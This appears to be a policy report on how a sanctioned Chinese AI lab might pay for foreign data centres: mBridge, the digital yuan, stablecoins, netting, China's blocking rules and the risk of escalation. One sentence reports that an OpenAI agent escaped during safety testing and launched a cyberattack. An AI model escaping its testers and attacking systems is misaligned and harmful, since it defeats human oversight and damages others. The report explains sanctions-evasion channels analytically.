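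China was preparing a commercial launch of mBridge in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (2026). The next month, Bank of China used mBridge for two transfers of more than $1.7 billion each (Wu, *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet*, 2026). Together they equalled 6% of the total the Atlantic Council had counted, so a few large demonstrations may account for more of that total than everyday trade does.

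The average mBridge payment in the Atlantic Council's count was about $14 million, close to the lab's rent. But Malaysia's central bank is not one of the five that run mBridge, so the lab could more easily use the platform to pay for a data centre in Thailand. A Thai landlord who wanted baht would need to find someone on the platform willing to trade them for digital yuan, and since digital yuan makes up 95% of the volume, there can't be many sellers of baht.

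The digital yuan is a direct claim on China's central bank, whereas an ordinary bank balance is a claim on a commercial bank. People in China had used it for about 16.7 trillion yuan of payments by the end of November 2025, according to The Next Web's *China signs up 26 financial institutions for digital-yuan cross-border payments*. Nearly all of these payments were domestic. In June 2026, 26 institutions became the first direct participants in a separate cross-border service, including Standard Chartered's Chinese arm and branches of Chinese banks in Thailand, Singapore, Laos and Qatar (Xinhua, 2026).

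This service could make yuan payments faster and cheaper, since conventional ones may pass through several intermediaries. It doesn't give foreign companies any new reason to want yuan. Standard Chartered has a large dollar-clearing business in New York and has paid US authorities more than $1 billion over sanctions failures, so it is unlikely to handle digital payments for a blocked lab.

### Stablecoins

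A stablecoin is a token on a public blockchain that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money. The largest is Tether's USDT, and each token is worth one dollar. If a buyer sends a seller 10 million USDT, the blockchain records the new owner within minutes and no bank takes part. The seller can keep the tokens, spend them, or find a trading platform that will exchange them for local currency.

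Russian companies turned to dollar stablecoins when banks in friendly countries began to fear secondary sanctions. RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine* calls dollar stablecoins "indispensable" for cross-border settlement in Russian military procurement. Cryptocurrency received by sanctioned entities rose by 694% in a year, according to Chainalysis, a firm that traces blockchain payments (Garcia (2026), in *Russia and Iran are increasingly turning to crypto*). The number of sanctioned entities also grew, which probably explains part of the rise.

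Payments in dollar stablecoins bypass correspondent banks but still depend on the dollar. Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, holds most of its reserves in US government debt, keeps that debt with American custodians, and can freeze tokens in any wallet. In March 2025 it froze about $28 million at Garantex, a Russian exchange under US sanctions, and Garantex suspended its services the same day. A US law of July 2025 requires stablecoin issuers that serve Americans to be able to carry out orders to freeze tokens. A lab that kept a month's rent in USDT could have it frozen, just as it could if the money were at a bank in New York.

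A7A5 is an attempt to avoid that danger. It is a rouble stablecoin backed by deposits at the state-owned Promsvyazbank and issued by a Kyrgyz company for A7, a Russian payments firm. By January 2026, less than a year after its launch, A7A5 had passed $100 billion in transactions across 41,300 accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Russia-Linked Stablecoin’s Transactions Top $100 Billion in Year* (2026). That total counts the same tokens again each time they move, so it does not measure trade. Elliptic, the analytics firm that collected the data, put actual trading volume at $17.3 billion.

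Daily transactions in A7A5 had also fallen from a peak of more than $1.5 billion to about $500 million. The United States had sanctioned A7 and A7A5's issuer in August 2025, and the EU had banned all dealings in A7A5 that October, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. A7 was still in business in October 2026, when it announced a global service for payments in digital assets. But foreign suppliers have little use for roubles in any form. A7A5's main purpose has been to help Russian companies obtain USDT, which puts their money back in a form that Tether can freeze.

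### Netting, barter and INSTEX

Netting avoids sending money across a border. Suppose a Russian importer owes a Chinese factory 100 million yuan, and a Chinese refinery owes a Russian oil company the same amount. The Russian importer can pay the Russian oil company in roubles, and the Chinese refinery can pay the Chinese factory in yuan, settling both debts. Reuters reported in April 2025 that large Russian banks had organised such an arrangement, which they called "The China Track", to make their payments less visible to Western regulators.

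Offsetting debts suits trade between China and Russia because the flows in both directions are large. In the first ten months of 2026, China sold Russia $109 billion of goods and bought more than $130 billion. Somebody still has to match the debts and guarantee that each side pays, and whoever does this becomes an obvious target for sanctions.

Barter needs no payment, but each side has to want what the other has. Russia's economy ministry published a guide to it in 2024. The following year Reuters found Chinese cars being traded for Russian wheat, and flax seed for household appliances, but it identified only eight such deals. An AI lab is unlikely to have goods like these to trade, but it could offer a data-centre operator free use of its models.

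Small regional banks, known as "burner banks" in the Russian border trade, handle payments through ordinary yuan accounts. This requires only that the banks have little dollar business to lose if the United States sanctions them. It is the least inventive of these methods, but it has probably helped Russian importers the most.

INSTEX, the European channel for trade with Iran, failed despite a sensible design and the backing of strong governments. It was a netting system in which European companies buying from Iran would pay European companies selling to Iran in euros, while a partner organisation in Tehran would arrange matching payments between Iranian companies in rials. No payment would pass through a bank in the United States or cross Iran's border.

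But Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, so it owed Iran little that INSTEX could set against what Iran owed for European exports. In 2019 the EU sold Iran more than €4 billion of goods and bought less than €1 billion. The founders also limited INSTEX at first to food, medicine and medical equipment, which US sanctions already exempted. Its first deal, worth about half a million euros, was for medical supplies.

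European exporters were the larger obstacle. In May 2019 a senior US Treasury official wrote to the head of INSTEX that anyone associated with it could lose access to the American financial system. A drug company with a billion dollars of American sales had no reason to risk them for a small order from Tehran, so it refused the order even though INSTEX could settle the payment.

Netting worked between Russia and China but failed between Europe and Iran, because Russia and China had balanced trade and many Chinese sellers had no American business to protect. A Chinese AI lab renting data centers in Malaysia or Thailand would also have trade in its favor, since China trades heavily with both countries, but it may not find many landlords without American business to protect.

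### What the detours cost Russia

Russian payments through small Chinese banks could take days or weeks in 2024. Intermediaries also charged fees, which Russian importers told reporters that year were between about 1% and 6%. The range is hard to narrow because neither side publishes prices.

Yuan ran short in Moscow in early September 2024, when the Russian subsidiaries of Chinese banks cut their lending and the overnight interest rate on yuan there rose above 200% a year. A Chinese lab would not have this problem, since it earns or raises yuan at home.

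The higher prices that sellers charged are better documented. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, found that between 2021 and 2024 Chinese exporters' prices for goods under Western export controls rose by an average of 87% for Russian buyers and 9% for buyers in other countries. The difference reflects smuggling risks and Russia's lack of other suppliers as well as payment costs, so it doesn't isolate the cost of losing access to the dollar.

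If an AI lab spent $1 billion a year on foreign computing, a 6% fee would cost it $60 million. That might bankrupt a start-up, but it wouldn't stop Alibaba. But with an 87% markup, the lab could rent little more than half as many chips on the same budget.

### Is the dollar losing its place?

A seller's willingness to take yuan depends partly on how many others will accept them from the seller. The table compares the yuan with the dollar, using data from Swift, the BIS and the IMF (as reported in ПРАЙМ's *Доля евро в резервах мировых центробанков выросла до 20,6%* (2026)).

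| Measure | Dollar | Yuan |
|---|---|---|
| All payments on SWIFT, October 2026 | 51.3% | 2.95% |
| The same without payments inside the eurozone, May 2026 | 59.10% | 2.18% |
| Trade finance on SWIFT, May 2026 | 82.50% | 7.00% |
| Central banks' currency reserves, second quarter of 2026 | 56.7% | about 2% |
| Currency trades with it on one side, April 2025 | 89% | 8.5% |

Pan Gongsheng's broader estimate of 6% to 7% for the yuan includes CIPS. He gave no dollar figure on the same basis, so his estimate can't be compared directly with the dollar's share.

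The political scientist Daniel McDowell argues in *Bucking the Buck* (2023) that American sanctions drive governments away from the dollar, because those that fear sanctions come to see their dollars as a political risk. Russia, for instance, halved the dollar's share of its reserves within three months in 2018, after new American sanctions on its tycoons. McDowell finds much more of this shift in reserves than in trade, where companies rather than governments choose the currency. Agathe Demarais, a former French Treasury official who wrote *Backfire* (2022), warned at the end of 2022 that unilateral US sanctions might have little effect within a decade.

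Several trends favor AI developers who want to avoid the dollar. China was settling 30% of its goods trade in yuan by 2026, up from 13% in 2019. The dollar's share of the world's reserves has fallen from more than 70% around 2000, and in a 2026 World Gold Council survey of 76 central banks, 74% expected it to be lower still in five years (Vale (2026), in *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold*). Another survey that year found for the first time that more central banks planned to cut their dollar holdings over the coming decade than to raise them (Chu (2026), in *Yuan viewed as effective portfolio diversification means*).

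Plans are weak evidence, and reserve shares are easy to misread. Statisticians convert holdings in every currency into dollars before adding them up, so the dollar's share falls when the dollar weakens, even if no central bank sells dollars. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found that exchange rates explained nearly all of one such fall in 2025. Central banks did actively buy euros in the second quarter of 2026, but the yuan's share of reserves is lower than it was in early 2022, before the West froze Russia's reserves.

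Brad Setser and Alex Etra think official reserves are the wrong place to look for Asian governments' new dollars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) shows that these governments have moved them out of reserves and into state banks and pension funds. China's five largest state banks held $2.5 trillion of foreign-currency assets at the end of 2025. According to official Chinese data, dollars make up about 70% of the commercial banks' foreign-currency assets abroad, compared with 55% of China's official reserves in 2019, the last year for which China gave a figure.

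The banks that an AI lab would most like to use have been accumulating dollars, which matters for sanctions as well as for the dollar's prestige. Each bank would risk a vast American business to serve one sanctioned customer. But carrying out the threat of sanctions would also do more harm to the United States, because the banks have invested those dollars in other people's bonds and loans.

Fair Observer's *China’s Use of Renminbi and CIPS Challenges US Dollar but Falls Short* (2026) replies to Steil that network effects explain why more CIPS members haven't led to more yuan outside China. Companies use the dollar because their suppliers and lenders do, and because they can hold it in a huge market of safe bonds. China limits how freely money can leave the country, which makes yuan less attractive to anyone who might need to sell a lot of them quickly. Atlantic Council's *The IMF’s boost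 to China’s currency is costing the world* (2026) blames those controls for helping to split the monetary system.

Garcia-Herrero (2026), in *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*, offers a way to reconcile the two camps. She thinks China is building a separate system for cross-border yuan, in which Chinese institutions supply, hold and clear most of the money. Such a system could grow for years without threatening the dollar's overall share and still serve a few customers whom Beijing wants to protect. McDowell and Demarais may therefore be right about sanctioned trade, which is what matters to an AI lab, even if they are wrong, so far, about the world economy.

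### Which sellers would take a lab's yuan?

Inside China, AI developers hardly need the dollar. Chip traders, server makers, power companies and engineers all want to be paid in yuan. So does a Chinese cloud company, even when the computers it rents out are in Singapore.

Paying in yuan or gold would not let a blocked lab buy from Nvidia or American cloud companies, because US law would forbid them to deal with it at all. TSMC would also refuse, because it uses American machines and most of its customers are American.

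A foreign data-centre operator must decide whether to accept rent in yuan. Suppose that out of every $10 million in rent, a Malaysian operator spends the equivalent of $4 million in ringgit on power, staff and land, and owes $6 million in dollars to its lenders and suppliers. A local bank can exchange yuan for ringgit fairly easily, since many Malaysian importers need yuan to buy Chinese goods. But the operator must also sell about 40 million yuan for dollars, and if the yuan falls by 3% against the dollar before the sale, the operator loses $180,000.

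Exchanging yuan for dollars also brings back the legal risk. The dollars will probably clear through New York, and OFAC could argue, as it did against British Arab Commercial Bank, that a sanctioned customer's money was behind the transfer. The landlord could avoid the exchange by spending its yuan on Chinese transformers, cooling equipment and servers, which many Asian operators buy anyway. The developer could then pay part of the rent in yuan at almost no extra cost, and a landlord who was still building might accept more yuan than one who was paying off loans.

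All this assumes that the landlord is willing to serve the lab, and many would refuse in any currency. An operator of Nvidia chips needs spare parts and software updates from American suppliers, and American cloud companies are among the biggest tenants of data centres in Johor. The landlord's loan agreements probably also forbid it to deal with sanctioned parties, so its lenders could demand immediate repayment if it did. A landlord that has borrowed $500 million would not risk that for a contract that brings in $24 million of profit a year.

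Bloomberg reports that private Chinese refiners have been more willing to buy Iranian oil than the large state companies, which depend more on the American financial system. For years Beijing quietly let its largest companies comply with such sanctions, but in May 2026 it publicly told firms to ignore sanctions on five refiners.

The equivalent of a private refiner would be a data-centre operator with Chinese owners, Chinese lenders and no American tenants, and such companies exist. But a cluster for training large models is far harder to run without American equipment than an oil refinery is, at least until Huawei has chips to spare for export. An operator that already owned Nvidia servers could accept payment in yuan and run the servers until they wore out, but it would struggle to buy the next generation.

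### How would foreign customers pay the lab?

Foreign customers have the opposite problem, because few own any yuan. Offshore yuan deposits reached a record of about 1.8 trillion yuan in early 2026, and more than half were in Hong Kong, according to a summary that accompanies Ding's report. Hong Kong also accounts for about 75% of yuan payments on SWIFT outside mainland China. Malaysia and Thailand are not among the fifteen largest centres for these payments, although SWIFT's figures exclude messages sent inside CIPS.

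Businesses that find a willing bank could pay in euros, but individual subscribers would need an alternative to Visa and Mastercard. China has been linking foreign payment apps to its own, and Tencent's payment company says it has connected nearly 50 foreign electronic wallets to a common gateway, 经济日报 reports. For now the link lets visitors pay in Chinese shops by scanning a code. Extending it to monthly subscriptions looks technically simple, but the foreign wallet companies use banks that have correspondent accounts in New York.

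## How could China and other governments respond?

The Chinese government has so far done more to protect five oil refiners from US sanctions than it has for any AI lab. The 2026 dispute over the refiners is the closest guide to what would happen if OFAC blocked a Chinese company that Beijing wanted to keep in business.

### The refinery dispute of 2026

China buys most of Iran's oil, and after the war with Iran began in February 2026, the US Treasury tried to stop Chinese refiners and banks from paying for that oil. On 15 April Treasury Secretary Bessent said he had sent letters to two unnamed Chinese banks. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026), he threatened secondary sanctions "if we can prove there is Iranian money flowing through your accounts". Fox Business' *Trump admin's Operation Epic Fury takes aim at banks handling Iranian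 money* reported that the letters also went to banks in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Oman.

On 24 April OFAC put Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian), one of China's largest private refiners, on the SDN list. Hengli had bought billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Global Network Fueling Iran's Oil Trade and Shadow Fleet*. Since March 2025 OFAC had listed four independent refiners, all smaller than Hengli, which can process about 400,000 barrels a day, according to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026).

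Hengli denied ever trading with Iran. It also said that it had no American assets and paid for its crude in yuan, according to Caixin's *China Counters U.S. Sanctions on Refineries With Blocking Order* (2026). Hengli had thus already taken two steps that an AI lab might take to prepare for sanctions.

Its share price still fell by as much as 10% after the listing, and Hengli's group cut the refinery's stake in its Singapore trading arm from 100% to 5%, passing the rest to Chinese local government entities. This took the trading arm outside OFAC's 50 percent rule, though some traders doubted that it would reassure business partners. An AI lab could likewise cut its stake in a subsidiary that rents servers for it in Malaysia, but OFAC could then list the subsidiary by name.

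On 2 May China's Ministry of Commerce issued a blocking order, its first under rules from January 2021. It forbade people and companies in China to recognise, enforce or observe the US sanctions on the five refiners.

### What the banks did

A few days earlier, another part of the Chinese government had given the banks nearly the opposite message. Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners* reports that the financial regulator told the largest banks to stop making new yuan loans to the five refiners and to review their dealings with these companies. It told the banks not to call in existing loans. The regulator gave these instructions orally, before the holiday that began on 1 May, and described the pause as temporary.

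The report relies on unnamed sources and does not establish whether the banks resumed lending after the blocking order. If it is right, US sanctions restricted a Chinese company's borrowing from Chinese banks in yuan, even though no American bank would have handled the loans. The regulator was apparently protecting the banks' access to dollars. For the same reason, the largest state banks have complied with US sanctions on Iran, North Korea and even senior officials in Hong Kong.

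China's biggest banks might therefore refuse to lend to a blocked AI lab, whatever the Ministry of Commerce said in public. This would hurt labs such as MiniMax and Z.ai less than it would hurt an oil refiner, because the labs get most of their money from investors, while a refiner needs constant credit to buy crude.

After visiting Beijing in mid-May, President Trump indicated that he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refiners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). In August, however, US officials were still describing Hengli as a major buyer of sanctioned Iranian oil, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Hengli Group company primary importer of sanctioned Iran crude oil*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

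By then the Treasury had begun a wider campaign, Operation Economic Outcast, to cut Iran's remaining financial links. Bessent would not say whether the campaign would target Chinese banks (Webindia123, *No one is above the reach of US sanctions*, 2026). Tang and Amiri found in *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* (2026) that the administration had so far sanctioned no major Chinese bank or business with ties to the US financial system. President Xi was due in Washington the following month.

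The banks that the Treasury did pursue were outside China. On 28 August it proposed to close the US correspondent accounts of Banque Misr UAE, which it said had processed about $1.8 billion for 103 companies with possible links to Iranian shadow banking, according to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes new economic sanctions on Iran* (2026). The "major bank" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions* was Russia's VTB, which had been under blocking sanctions since 2022. A round of sanctions in October hit an Iraqi bank and a front company in Hong Kong (IANS's *US sanctions Hong Kong, Dubai-linked networks in fresh Iran squeeze* (2026)).

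### China's laws against foreign sanctions

Since 2020 China has built up a set of laws that let it punish foreigners for imposing sanctions, and punish companies for obeying them.

| Law or rule | What it allows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List, 2020 | The Ministry of Commerce can restrict a foreign company's trade with China and investment there | 76 companies added in 2025, mostly defence firms |
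| Blocking Rules, January 2021 | The ministry can forbid people and firms in China to comply with a named foreign sanction | First order in May 2026, for the five refiners |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, June 2021 | The government can freeze a foreigner's assets in China; Chinese companies can sue anyone who carries out a foreign sanction against them | 113 people and organisations added in 2024, and 39 in 2025 |
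| Regulation on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction, April 2026 | The government can forbid cooperation with foreign measures that it considers overreach, including investigations | First used in May 2026, against an EU subsidy investigation |

The counts come from WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, which calls the effect of such listings largely symbolic. Most of the targets are American arms makers that sell weapons to Taiwan and do little business in China. Beijing has usually listed their defence subsidiaries and spared the parent companies, which sell it civilian aircraft and other goods.

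The Blocking Rules are instead aimed at companies caught between US sanctions and Chinese law. Suppose OFAC blocked Moonshot and a Chinese bank stopped processing its rent payments. Moonshot would have to report this to the Ministry of Commerce within 30 days. A group of government departments would then decide whether the United States was wrongly applying its law outside its borders. If so, the ministry could order companies not to comply with the sanctions, and Moonshot could sue a bank that complied anyway.

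China's Blocking Rules cover foreign measures that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries. Moonshot's rent payments to a Malaysian landlord would count as such business. The rules probably would not cover a New York bank's refusal to handle those payments, because Stephenson Harwood's *China's first use of Blocking Rules against U.S. sanctions on Chinese refineries* (2026) interprets the May order as leaving primary sanctions alone unless the United States applies them abroad.

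Lawyers disagree about whether the order could bind the landlord's bank in Kuala Lumpur. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) says the order applies to Chinese people and companies, including foreign firms' Chinese subsidiaries. Stephenson Harwood thinks the order might also cover a Singaporean bank's refusal to honour a letter of credit for Hengli, and that a Chinese court could enforce a judgment against the bank's assets in China. The disagreement makes no practical difference to a Malaysian bank with no assets there.

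The April 2026 regulation may reach further. China first used it on 15 May, when it forbade any organisation or individual to help the EU investigate Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The European Commission had reportedly demanded records from Chinese banks. A similar order could stop Chinese banks from telling US investigators which foreign data centres a lab was paying.

### A bank that must break one law or the other

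Suppose OFAC has blocked the lab described in the first section, and Beijing has responded with a blocking order. If the lab's Shanghai bank sends the $10 million rent in yuan, it risks losing its correspondent account in New York. If the bank refuses, the ministry can fine it and the lab can sue it for losses. The bank can also apply for an exemption from the order, and the ministry should normally decide within 30 days.

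The Chinese penalties look much smaller than the loss of a New York account. The Blocking Rules do not specify the size of the fine, and the damages would be related to the payment the bank refused. Partly for this reason, Stephenson Harwood expects international banks to comply with US sanctions.

A bank that freezes a payment because of US sanctions can face a lawsuit in China. In July 2023 Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million through two American correspondent banks to an oil trader in Hong Kong. The money never arrived. Seven months later OFAC listed the trader as a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the banks then told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC. Haiyue was not under sanctions. In early 2026 it sued the two banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the full sum plus interest. Morrison Foerster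 lists both cases as pending.

An earlier case shows how a company might satisfy both governments. In 2024 a Chinese marine engineering firm had a Chinese court seize a foreign vessel after its customer stopped paying because of sanctions. The firm obtained a settlement of about 86 million yuan ($12 million) within 39 days, according to Caixin's *Inside China's Evolving Anti-Sanctions Playbook* (2026). Stephenson Harwood describes what appears to be the same dispute and adds that the European customer paid only after the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) had given it a licence.

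Banks may also be able to refuse some payments without breaking the order. CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026), written by a Chinese lawyer, argues that a bank normally doesn't breach the order by ending a transaction that has become impossible in practice, but does if it refuses one it could have completed. On that reading, a Chinese bank could decline the lab's dollar payments, because a New York bank would freeze them, but would have to carry out the lab's yuan payments.

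Beijing owns the large state banks, so it could quietly exempt them from its blocking order and give the lab's business to a minor bank, as it once did with Bank of Kunlun. The order would then mainly frighten foreign banks and private Chinese companies.

### Rare earths

China could respond much more powerfully by restricting exports of rare earths and magnets than by filing lawsuits. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery, and makes about the same share of the strongest magnets.

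On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets.

The two countries cut their tariffs in mid-May, but shipments were slow to recover. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts to China. After talks in London in June, China promised to approve more magnet exports and the United States lifted the new restrictions.

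The next round of restrictions is more relevant to sanctions. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed firms, adding thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign products that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese material. It also required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips. On 30 October, Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea to suspend both the American ownership rule and China's October controls for a year.

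China forced the United States to shelve a rule that would have greatly widened a blacklist, but not to remove the main chip controls it had imposed since 2022. It is also hard to say how much rare earths contributed to the tariff reduction, since American importers were desperate for lower tariffs anyway.

China used a similar method against the Netherlands. After the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, on 30 September 2025, China banned exports of some Nexperia components that European carmakers relied on. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November. But a Dutch court had separately removed the Chinese owner's control of the company, and in May 2026 the owner was still suing to regain it.

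In 2025 Beijing restricted rare earth exports in response to measures that affected China's whole economy or thousands of companies, but it does not seem to have done so to defend the refiners. It would probably keep such restrictions for something comparable, such as sanctions on Alibaba or a major bank, because each use gives other countries a reason to build their own mines and magnet factories. The Pentagon, for example, bought a stake in the American rare earth producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price.

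### Beijing's replies over AI

When US officials threatened in July 2026 to sanction Chinese labs for distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that the labs had relied on it. The ministry accused American companies of distilling Chinese models themselves, and pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It promised to take "all measures necessary" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests, but also called for more dialogue on AI. The full reply is in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

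China's response to the sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus in October was sharper in tone. It called them "egregious" and said it would take "necessary measures", without specifying any, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The targets were minor, so this response is weak evidence of how China would defend Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The US government has been cautious about restricting the leading labs, even with measures that would not affect their payments. It held off adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, Stan reported in June 2026, citing Reuters. An interagency committee had approved listing all of them in 2025, and companies it approves are normally listed. The government would presumably be more hesitant to freeze DeepSeek's money than to restrict its purchases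 of American technology.

China could also retaliate by restricting foreigners' access to its AI models. According to Reuters, it was considering this in July, and Chinese models accounted for about 60% of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter. That month Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to contain a cyberattack by an OpenAI agent that had escaped during safety testing. The safeguards on closed American models had prevented them from helping. China could withhold new models, but it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, and its labs would lose foreign customers.

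### AI safety talks

In July the United States and China were planning talks on AI for September, together with the summit between Trump and Xi. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that retaliation for sanctions could "scuttle" both. He thought the likelihood of this depended on how many companies the United States targeted and how severely.

Nobody has tested his warning, because the United States has not blocked any of the leading labs. It is still plausible, since China has suspended talks over other disputes. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

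How much it would matter to lose the talks depends on what they could achieve. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, hopes for common standards on testing before release and limits on the most advanced open models. Such an agreement could cover models that payment sanctions would barely affect, including those of labs that earn and spend only yuan. But if the talks would produce only general statements, losing them would matter little. Sanctions might even give Beijing a reason to negotiate, if the United States offered to lift them in return for something specific.

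### From a start-up to a state bank

The danger grows with the target, and so does the harm to American and allied finance.

| Target | Dollar business at stake | Harm to American and allied finance | Likely Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A start-up such as Zhisuan | Too little to matter to any large bank | Negligible | Protests |
| A leading lab such as Moonshot or MiniMax | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year in rent and sales | Losses for the lab's investors and landlords | A blocking order, lawsuits, an end to AI talks |
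| A national champion such as Alibaba | Billions of dollars of bonds and a worldwide trading business | Losses for bondholders, shareholders in New York and data-centre lenders across Asia | Export controls on rare earths or other goods |
| A major state bank such as ICBC | Very roughly $350 billion of dollar assets | Missed payments to banks and investors around the world | Retaliation across trade and finance |

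The figure for a state bank is the average for the five largest, assuming that dollars make up about 70% of their combined $2.5 trillion in foreign-currency assets. That average is almost 200 times the $1.8 billion that the Treasury accused Banque Misr UAE of processing.

A US export rule gives some idea of how lenders might react to measures against a national champion. Loans to data centres in South-East Asia had grown from almost nothing to $49 billion in two years, largely because Chinese technology companies wanted to rent the computers. After the Commerce Department's November rule on access to advanced chips, Citi, Standard Chartered and Singapore's main banks began to review their loans to projects connected with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026). One delayed loan, for $6.6 billion, was to a company owned by the American investment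 firm Bain Capital.

Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, puts the four affected loans at $7.8 billion and notes that no lender was reported to have cancelled a deal. Blocking sanctions on Alibaba would harm lenders more than the chip curbs, because a bank could not lawfully collect interest through New York if the money came from a blocked tenant.

In September 2019 the United States sanctioned a tanker subsidiary of COSCO, the Chinese state shipping group, for carrying Iranian oil. Oil companies cancelled bookings with other COSCO ships too, and freight rates for the largest tankers reached record levels within weeks. OFAC lifted the sanctions at the end of January 2020, two weeks after the United States and China signed a trade deal.

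Small Chinese banks are much safer targets than large ones. In 2017 the Treasury cut off Bank of Dandong, a lender near the North Korean border, and Beijing did little more than object. When the EU sanctioned two rural Chinese banks in July 2025 for helping Russia, China responded the next month by sanctioning two small Lithuanian banks, at least one of which said it had no business in China.

If the United States closed the American accounts of a major Chinese state bank such as ICBC, the bank could not repay many of its dollar debts on time, even though it had the money. The banks and funds that had lent to it would then be short of dollars, and Chinese importers could not pay for American crops through ICBC. The Federal Reserve might have to lend to banks that were waiting for ICBC's money.

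A hack in November 2023 showed, on a small scale, how disrupting a Chinese bank can affect US markets. Hackers disabled ICBC's New York brokerage, which settles trades in US government bonds for other firms. The brokerage temporarily owed BNY Mellon, an American bank, about $9 billion, and ICBC had to put in more capital. Markets coped, but the hack affected only one subsidiary, and ICBC could still send it dollars.

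The Treasury has options between a warning letter and complete exclusion. It could let American banks keep ICBC's accounts on strict conditions, or issue general licences for existing debts. It could also penalise a foreign branch rather than the parent bank, as it proposed for the Emirati arm of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state bank. Action against a Chinese bank's Malaysian subsidiary might be enough to stop a lab from paying its rent. But other banks might take it as a sign that the parent was next and stop lending to the whole group.

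### Europe's blocking law and reluctant partners

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 was one of the models for China's Blocking Rules. It forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions and lets them recover losses from those who do. The EU adopted it in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in August 2018 to the Iran sanctions that Trump was restoring. It applies only to US laws listed in its annex, so it would not protect an AI developer until the EU added the relevant law. The 2018 additions took about two months.

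The EU's blocking statute did not stop European companies from leaving Iran. In Germany the maximum fine for breaking it is €500,000, while BNP Paribas paid the United States almost $9 billion for violating US sanctions. It is also hard to prove why a company ended a contract. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about a German phone company that had cut off Iran's Bank Melli. It held that a company need not give a reason when it ends a contract, but must show that it had another reason if there is evidence that it was obeying the sanctions. Judges must also consider whether the fine would be out of proportion to what the company would lose in the United States. The phone company's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half its revenue there.

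The statute can occasionally change an individual decision. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American fund was buying it. Austria began proceedings against BAWAG, which restored the accounts after getting permission from the United States.

European governments would have more reason to resist sanctions on Mistral than on DeepSeek. They have their own disputes with Beijing, including the one over Nuctech, and some European companies compete with Chinese labs. But they might still object to sanctions on Alibaba that cost European investors money, or refuse to copy them. In that case the United States would have to rely on companies' fear of its penalties, as it did with Iran after 2018.

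Malaysia's position matters more than the EU's for a lab's computing abroad. Malaysian ministers told visiting US Treasury officials in 2024 that their country recognises only United Nations sanctions. Malaysian banks still have to protect their New York accounts, so they might block the lab's payments despite this policy. But the policy could make the lab harder to find, because American officials would need help from local authorities to learn which company was really using a data centre.

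### How much should the risk of escalation count?

Those who think the risk is exaggerated can cite China's past behavior. China has mostly aimed its counter-sanctions at arms makers, and it responded to the EU's sanctions on two small banks by sanctioning two small banks itself. Trump's visit to Beijing went ahead three weeks after OFAC blocked Hengli, a far larger company than Moonshot. Edgard Kagan of CSIS told Tang and Amiri that China tends to avoid crossing explicit American red lines while ignoring the spirit of the demands. The Chinese regulator's advice on loans to the refiners fits that pattern and suggests that the Treasury can influence large Chinese banks without sanctioning any of them.

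The argument that the risk of Chinese retaliation is decisive rests on how the United States has behaved. It has warned Chinese banks over Iran but has not sanctioned a major one, even in wartime. It held off on listing DeepSeek and suspended its ownership rule after China restricted rare earths. But the Associated Press (2026) reported that in April the Treasury was also waiving sanctions on some Russian and Iranian oil to restrain prices, so Chinese retaliation was not the administration's only concern.

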